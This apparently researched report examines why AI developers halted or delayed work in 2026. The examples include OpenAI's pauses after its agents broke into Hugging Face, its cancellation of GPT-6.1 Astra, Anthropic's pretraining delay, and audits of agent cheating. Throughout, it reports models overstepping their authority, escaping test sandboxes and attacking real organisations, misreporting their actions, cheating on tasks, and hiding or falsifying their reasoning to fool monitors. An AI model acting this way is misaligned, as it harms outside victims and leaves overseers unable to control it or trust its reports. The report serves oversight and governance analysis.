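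OpenAI says that the larger runs it held back, including the large reinforcement learning run, were for future versions of Astra, so the hold slowed those models more than the one it was about to launch. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. It is unclear whether the run had already started before the hold, since OpenAI called it "planned" on 18 August and wrote of having "restarted" it two weeks later. It is also unclear when the hold began, but it lasted at least ten days, and about forty if OpenAI imposed it as soon as the alert came on 19 July. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

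OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating and 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed". Semafor reported that access would at first be limited to businesses, so they could deal with weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI ended the delay on its own judgement that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

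Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the finding delayed the launch. The company says it delayed parts of the release, but Axios noted on 7 August that the timing had been unclear even before the pause. OpenAI did its protective work in August, when the Critical rating was still provisional, and it did not stop anything further after the formal confirmation. If it had waited for certainty, it would have had to choose in September between a longer delay and a launch without the new safeguards.

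### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks after launching it, the company cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that version behaved worse. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), summarizing the Journal's report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, wrote that the model was due in October and was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

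The finding came from OpenAI's internal tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, named two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions properly. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that the agent went beyond the scope of its tasks. A user who hands over a long task depends on both behaviours. If an agent oversteps its permissions, the user can undo some of the damage when the agent reports it truthfully, but a false report hides the need to undo anything.

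Among the events of 2026, this one comes closest to a simple case of an audit stopping a model. OpenAI intended to launch the model, but it found a dangerous tendency in its own planned tests and cancelled the launch, giving that tendency as the reason. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also described the cancellation as the company's own choice. No victim had complained this time, unlike in July, when Hugging Face did. The October date is known only from press reports, though, so outsiders can't compare the decision with a published plan.

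OpenAI's loss was also limited. The cancelled model was an upgrade to one it had been selling for 25 days, and it had launched two others, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before the cancellation. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's system card on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not present dots as a replacement for the cancelled model, but they gave customers who wanted an agent to work unattended something new that week.

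OpenAI may not have discarded the work behind GPT-6.1. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short note on the Journal's report, says that the company planned to use the same base model, the product of pretraining, for further research. If the note is right, OpenAI kept the most expensive part of the cancelled product, or close to it. This is second-hand evidence, but it fits what followed. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by 17 November, when Epoch AI published test results for it. The cancellation therefore left OpenAI without an improved Astra for about seven weeks at most.

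### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay too, but news reports disagreed about what was being delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to a model's public release, with limits on employees' use of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, referred to the release in the headline but described a delay in training in the text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, described only a delay in training, while Eadicicco described a pause in the general release of advanced models.

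All of them were reporting on one essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei describes four separate measures there, and the six weeks belong to only one of them:

- **Pretraining.** Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **General release.** It "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. Some launches slipped as a result.
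- **Internal use.** It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, and limited the model's use while staff tested it further and strengthened the controls.
- **Research use.** After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones.

Johnson mistakenly applied the six-week pause to the release, whereas Eadicicco and the Associated Press each correctly described a different measure. According to the key passage, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed the pretraining mainly to improve alignment and security, because it wanted a higher standard of both for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

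The release pause was also tied more closely to a finding than the pretraining delay was. Anthropic paused releases because it found that its classifiers fell short of what it believes more capable models require. That is a fairly ordinary audit result, though it concerns the safeguards around the models. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the pretraining delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, accordingly described the decision as proactive. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nolan reported that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought them overblown, so they are a poor basis for doubting Amodei's explanation.

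A better reason for doubt is that outsiders can't easily see a delay in pretraining. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power to refine them, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a public pretence. The first reader's suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders seem to have learned of the November starting date from the same essay that announced the delay, and a developer can keep refining and selling existing models while it postpones the next one.

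Anthropic did take other steps that would make little sense if the delay were only for show. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Johnson reported that it has also embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. These evaluators may be able to check whether Anthropic really delayed the run, if it lets them see how it uses its computing power and publish what they find.

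Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, although one day's trading can reflect many things. The delay was still in effect in early December. Anthropic imposed it and will also decide when to end it, and will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

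### The halts and delays of 2026

These halts don't reflect all the dangers developers learned of in 2026. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that models had escaped from sandboxes during internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table lists the cases above and gives each activity its own row, because the companies often announced several measures together. It leaves out the 14-day wait because that is a standing rule for future models.

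| What stopped | Finding, and who made it | What went on | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research model behind the break-in, July | Attack on Hugging Face; detected by Hugging Face, traced by OpenAI | Work on other models | No end announced | Still locked away when OpenAI last reported |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release, July–August | The same attack | Other research, customer products | Two weeks, exact dates unpublished | Better isolation and monitoring; smaller-scale work restarted first |
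| OpenAI: largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | The same attack, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Smaller training runs and evaluations | At least ten days, perhaps forty | New safety and security requirements, 28 August |
| OpenAI: Astra work outside the new security rules, from 7 August | Possible Critical hacking ability; OpenAI's evaluations and experts | Astra work that met the rules | Different for each job | Each job's move to a secure environment |
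| OpenAI: parts of Astra's release | The same evaluations | Development under the new rules | Unknown, as no earlier launch date was public | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards sufficed; launch on 3 September |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions; OpenAI's internal tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna; launch of dots | Permanent | Nothing; GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 17 November |
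| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, announced 30 November | Misuse classifiers below the required standard; Anthropic | Sales of existing models | Open-ended | Due to end when the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model, announced 30 November | Need for more testing and stronger controls; Anthropic | Limited internal use | Not stated | Not stated |
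| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, announced 30 November | No incident; alignment and security below a newly raised standard; Anthropic | Work on models already pretrained | At least six weeks, to January | Due for review in January |

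## What makes a developer stop rather than carry on?

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed every halt in the table above, and both also carried on after other bad findings. Comparing those decisions gives some idea of what tips a company towards stopping. A developer may be more likely to stop if:

- people with influence recognise the finding as serious;
- under a rule written beforehand, those who want to carry on have to show that it is safe;
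- the danger threatens the company itself;
- the company can halt part of its work and keep the rest going;
- a particular person has the authority to stop the work;
- the company can bear the commercial cost.

### Recognising the danger

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

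*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions about frontier AI, cites a United Nations scientific panel on this delay. According to the panel, engineers saw some of the traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. That audit was an investigation that, by OpenAI's account, began with the security alert of 19 July rather than as a planned examination.

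OpenAI attributes the delay partly to poor communication, which led the leaders handling the July outage to treat it as a security fault to patch. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

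OpenAI did stop when its own monitoring found a problem. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that the company paused internal use of a model built for long, open-ended tasks after monitoring of its employees' work with the model revealed misbehaviour that the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had restored limited access by 21 July.

A developer has to recognise a danger before it can stop work over it, but recognition isn't enough. The responders of 27 June already knew that agents were moving through the network by an unauthorised channel, and they let the evaluation continue. Recognising broader risks isn't enough either. In September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer",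 as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

### A rule written beforehand

Without a rule, an employee who wants to stop has to persuade colleagues that the danger is real while the work continues. Anyone with doubts on 27 June was in that position. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, the activity stops unless responders can show that the alarm is false. The Critical threshold had a similar effect on Astra, since OpenAI began restricting work on the model when it only suspected that the rating applied.

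Anthropic had no such rule to apply that month when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its employees were making heavy use of Mythos 5 and of an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic may have been right, since a low risk can be low enough to carry on. But a one-step rise in the estimate does not by itself trigger either promise to delay in its policy, and outsiders can't tell what estimate would have led the company to stop.

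Written thresholds explain only some of the halts. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for misalignment, yet the company halted reinforcement learning in July and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its models had misbehaved. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The company seems to have relied more on judgement than on a standard fixed in advance.

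Outside scientists mostly approved of the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how OpenAI had reached it. A threshold would make that easier to check, and it also seems to make a company act earlier, at least on the dangers that the people who wrote the threshold had foreseen.

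### Danger to the company itself

A developer bears the full loss when its models break into its own systems, but only part of the harm they do to strangers. The July agents harmed outsiders and also broke into OpenAI's own systems, reading 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI therefore had selfish reasons to stop, and its longest training halt followed this incident.

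A few weeks earlier, though, OpenAI had carried on after damage to its own systems. Agents had gained administrator access to its software store on 26 June, and in July the company repaired the store and continued its evaluations.

Not every halt follows an attack on the developer. Beaumont reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The direct victims were outsiders, but accessing government websites without authorisation could also get the company into trouble.

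Anthropic responded more mildly to a similar discovery. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and entered the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic concluded in August that it did not need to pause. Because the intrusions hit outsiders, this fits the idea that companies react more strongly when they are victims themselves. But OpenAI's incident was also much larger, with agents running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that could explain the difference just as well.

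### Partial halts and their price

All of the halts of 2026 were partial. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* noted that even the best known, the two-week pause in training, was narrower than the word "pause" implies. A company that can stop one run, or restrict access to one model, can act on a finding without giving up its whole research programme. That probably makes companies more likely to respond, but it can also make a sufficient response less likely if managers settle for a narrow measure when the danger calls for a broad one.

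OpenAI says its response to the break-in came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but its sales continued. In early September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public, and trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI dealt with this conflict by announcing a broad release of Astra without its strongest hacking abilities. At the same time, Anthropic launched updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models, partly to answer complaints that the originals refused requests too readily. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken individual safeguards even when no launch date is in dispute.

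A company that faces lawsuits and nervous governments may also stop because it has something to gain from being seen to hold back a dangerous product. OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 the day before both its annual developer conference and a planned meeting between technology executives and President Trump about AI. The Wall Street Journal had already broken the story, though, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.

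None of these halts involved withdrawing a model that customers were already paying for, so they don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing its main source of income. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research doubted in 2024 that catching a model misbehaving would persuade its developer to withdraw it, because the developer would have strong incentives to keep using something so valuable. This has not yet been properly tested. How much a company would lose by stopping also depends on what its rivals would do in the meantime.

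### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every frontier developer to name in public who inside the company can stop a training run, a release or an agent already at work. By this they mean the power to stop it, which is more than the right to object or recommend a delay. They consider an answer meaningful only if it contains four things:

- **A named owner.** The company identifies a person with defined authority, rather than a committee or a job title.
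- **A date.** It states when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
- **A number.** It publishes something others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.
- **A stop that has been used.** Someone has exercised the power, or tested it under independent observation. Otherwise the company admits that neither has happened.

OpenAI has stopped some work, but it meets this standard only in part. Its framework lets the chief executive delegate the final decision, so outsiders don't know who decided to cancel GPT-6.1, or whether anyone objected. The 30-minute rule specifies a time, but it applies to "responders" in general, and OpenAI has not reported how often they have used it. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

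Anthropic modeled its embedded evaluators on bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank supervisor can also give orders and freeze a product, and that its pay does not depend on the bank's goodwill. As far as they can tell, no developer has described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. They add that such powers achieve little if nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator was concerned about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers to act, but it never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

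The on-call staff of 27 June, though, considered whether the evaluation should stop and decided that it didn't need to. They seem to have had the power to stop it, or at least a say, but to have lacked the understanding, so a lack of authority doesn't explain the missed warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that authority is useless without timely information, and they concede that the governance theories they draw on don't show that their proposals would work.

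Authority may matter more when employees see a danger and executives disagree. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. According to these sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

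The sources are understandably anonymous, but that makes their account hard to check. They were describing models the companies had so far withheld, so their accusation is mostly about what executives might do later. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to a delay in pretraining that allowed more time for security work. Anthropic's point is a good one, and it applies to any company that responds to a bad finding by using the model only in-house. For example, the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release.

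### Models that misbehaved and stayed in use

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan started publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares misbehaviour across developers. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan ran on 20 models. Each model faces 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

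OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the two worst results, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four models were already on the market. By early December, their developers had had only a few days to react to the published scores, so it's too soon to say that anyone ignored the scores. Google and SpaceXAI could have run similar tests before launch, but it is not public whether they did or what they concluded.

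A high rate of cheating isn't always a reason to withdraw a model, because the harm depends on what the agent can access and whether the user can check its work. If a user asks for a short program and then tests it, a cheating agent mostly wastes time. The same agent could do lasting damage if it works overnight with permission to delete files. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. If the rate in the test carried over to real work, even GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks.

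The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cheating by AI models in its cybersecurity tests. It counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the harm could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stays the same. A more capable model can cheat in ways that do more damage and are harder to detect.

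Persistence made GPT-6.1 more useful and its faults more dangerous, which could explain why OpenAI cancelled it for exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions while other companies went on selling models with similar faults. A company might reasonably tolerate more cheating in a weaker model. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the opposing view stated in its title, and there is some evidence for it. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Keeping Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash on sale for work that users can check is defensible, but it's much harder to defend offering a model for unattended work with broad permissions when it cheats in half its test runs.

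AISI's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a more serious case. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, saw a growing problem of control. AISI's October follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful.

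Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month, but it had kept the model in use. Employees were still relying on Mythos 5 in mid-August, after news of the tests came out, and the updated Mythos followed in September.

That decision can reasonably be defended because AISI had left internet access on and switched the cyber safeguards off, and customers were not using the model under those conditions. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards work as well, but it does show why a bad result without safeguards need not rule out selling a model. Heavy internal use needs a separate justification, because the July break-in happened where OpenAI had left many of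 its customer safeguards off. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so Anthropic can't be sure how much of the improvement is real.

### Why the record can't settle the causes

The 2026 record contains about a dozen halts and delays, all by two companies, and several have the same cause. By early August OpenAI had recognised a serious danger and found intruders in its systems. It could also stop some work without stopping all of it, and it had a new model close to a written threshold. Because all four conditions were present at once, nobody can tell which mattered most, or whether OpenAI would have halted training without one of them. According to Axios, the slowdown of Astra might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking abilities, so there may be no earlier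 public case to compare it with.

Most of what outsiders know about motives comes from the companies, which have an incentive to present a halt as a matter of principle. Even the most thorough outside inquiry, by Wijk and colleagues, doesn't help much, because it covered only 26 June to 13 July and so left out both the sighting in May and the decision to stop training.

Decisions to carry on are harder still to study, because a company can make one without telling anybody. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. There were far fewer halts, but we can't calculate from this how often developers stop when they find a danger, because many of the incidents may not have justified a halt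 and METR can't count incidents that developers didn't disclose.

The law lets developers keep much of this hidden. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents, but only after a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the main model behind the break-in was never on the market. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios in September that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that it was "not alone in this".

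METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each important decision before acting on it, including who objected and whether the objection changed anything. If OpenAI had kept such a record on 27 June, investigators could now read why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

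## What do rivals do when they learn of a danger?

A developer that learns of a danger in a rival's model can search its own models for the same fault, copy the rival's safeguards, halt similar work, or try to get ahead while the rival deals with the problem. One company can do several of these at once. Within about six weeks of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic had searched its own records, tightened its test environments, paused some training and launched a new model.

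### Searching for the same fault

OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found suspicious runs that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, and it published them on 30 July.

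All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

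The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic later admitted that its security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, as OpenAI had. But OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, while Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, so a search for OpenAI's exact fault would have missed all three incidents.

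Anthropic's first AI-driven search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, the company found a set of runs that the search had skipped. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe, which is fairly reassuring. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's written reasoning could lead one of its newer monitors to treat an attack as simulated, so a review by an AI that finds nothing isn't conclusive.

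Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. The later assessment found that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A rival that had read only the July post could reasonably have concluded that closing the internet connection was enough.

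Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Irregular worked for several developers and says it notified all the relevant ones in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). On 5 August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access, as Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog. Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, counted Meta as the third developer in about two weeks to disclose such a breach.

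Google's case became public only on 18 September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. In May, during an Irregular test, Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Google said that the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, that the three companies had been told, and that it had worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) said Google "kept it quiet for months". If Google first heard about the hacks from Irregular in late July, it kept quiet for about seven weeks. Either way, Google seems to have dealt with the fault without publishing anything that developers who weren't Irregular's clients could have learned from.

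### Copying the safeguard

Anthropic credits OpenAI with prompting one of its security repairs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's account had made clear that it needed to harden the sandbox itself. Until then, Anthropic had largely relied on configuring each environment correctly. It moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for ways out so that it could close them.

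Anthropic also built a classifier to detect when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared this to OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The two companies may have developed these tools independently, since both had just discovered that nobody was watching their evaluations closely enough.

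Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a common set of practices. Before each evaluation, testers should check that the sandbox has no route to the internet and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because a model stuck on an impossible task often looks for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents had done. The instructions should forbid the model to use the internet rather than tell it that there is none. A monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds. If testers follow the same practices for their other clients, any of Anthropic's rivals among those clients will benefit without having to copy Anthropic.

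The details OpenAI published also helped research. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. It then put the model in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, which it could not have built from a bare announcement that something had gone wrong. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, while none of the released Claude models in the comparison behaved as badly. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for the details.

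### Did Anthropic copy the halt?

Anthropic said in the same post that it had paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It had also paused training on higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model trains, for "several weeks". Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the classifier. Anthropic did not say when the pause began, but if it followed the 23 July discovery, the training that had resumed was paused for less than six weeks.

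Nolan called Anthropic the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI, which paused for two weeks. Both companies partly blamed their reinforcement learning environments for the misbehaviour, and both turned to METR for an outside review. It's hard to say which company stopped more training, because Anthropic's pause may have lasted longer but covered only the riskier environments, and nobody outside the company knows what share of its training those made up.

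Anthropic probably didn't get the idea of pausing from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI announced its halt on 18 August, less than two weeks before Anthropic reported that most of a several-week pause was over. Anthropic's pause must have begun before that announcement, although Anthropic could have heard about OpenAI's halt privately. More likely, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, and what the search found, along with an incident the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, led it to pause.

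Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, contrasted the disclosure with Anthropic's position in mid-August that it did not need to pause. The two statements can be reconciled, because the earlier one concerned its models' growing capability and the pause concerned leaky environments. But anyone at OpenAI who read the news that month would have thought Anthropic was training at full speed. A halt can't encourage rivals to hold back if they don't know about it, though it can still make the company's own models safer.

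Google and Meta, which had learned of similar break-ins by their own models, had not announced a halt in training by the time Anthropic did. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought OpenAI's pause could be a guide for handling later safety concerns, Axios reported. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

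### Using the gap to get ahead

Showing that a rival exploited a halt would require evidence that it moved up a launch or expanded a training run because a competitor had stopped. The public evidence is mostly dates. TechTarget's *Weekly news roundup* reports that Google released three new Gemini models in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, but Google must have prepared them before it knew of any halt.

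The evidence from the autumn is more suggestive. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 on 28 September and had no improved Astra to sell for about seven weeks. Google kept releasing models during almost exactly that period. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Another of Google's new models, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on 28 October, though only selected users could try it. When Neon was released, it ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

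A frontier model takes months to build, so the cancellation can't be why Google built these models. At most, it affected when Google released them. Google's lead was also brief. Still, Google took first place a month after OpenAI held back a model, and managers deciding on the next halt may remember that, whether or not Google intended it.

Anthropic faced the same pressure in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. A week later, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of GPT-6 Astra before it sold shares to the public. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter,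 a service that passes developers' requests to different models, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

This is evidence of competitive pressure, but not of a rival exploiting a halt, because Anthropic was reacting to a launch. The report also came from anonymous sources, one of whom said that Anthropic was assessing the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic was still well ahead in revenue, and some investors did not regard Astra as a serious threat. OpenAI had just withdrawn from the competition to go public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed on 12 September that it would not do so in 2026, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time.

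### What Moonshot did

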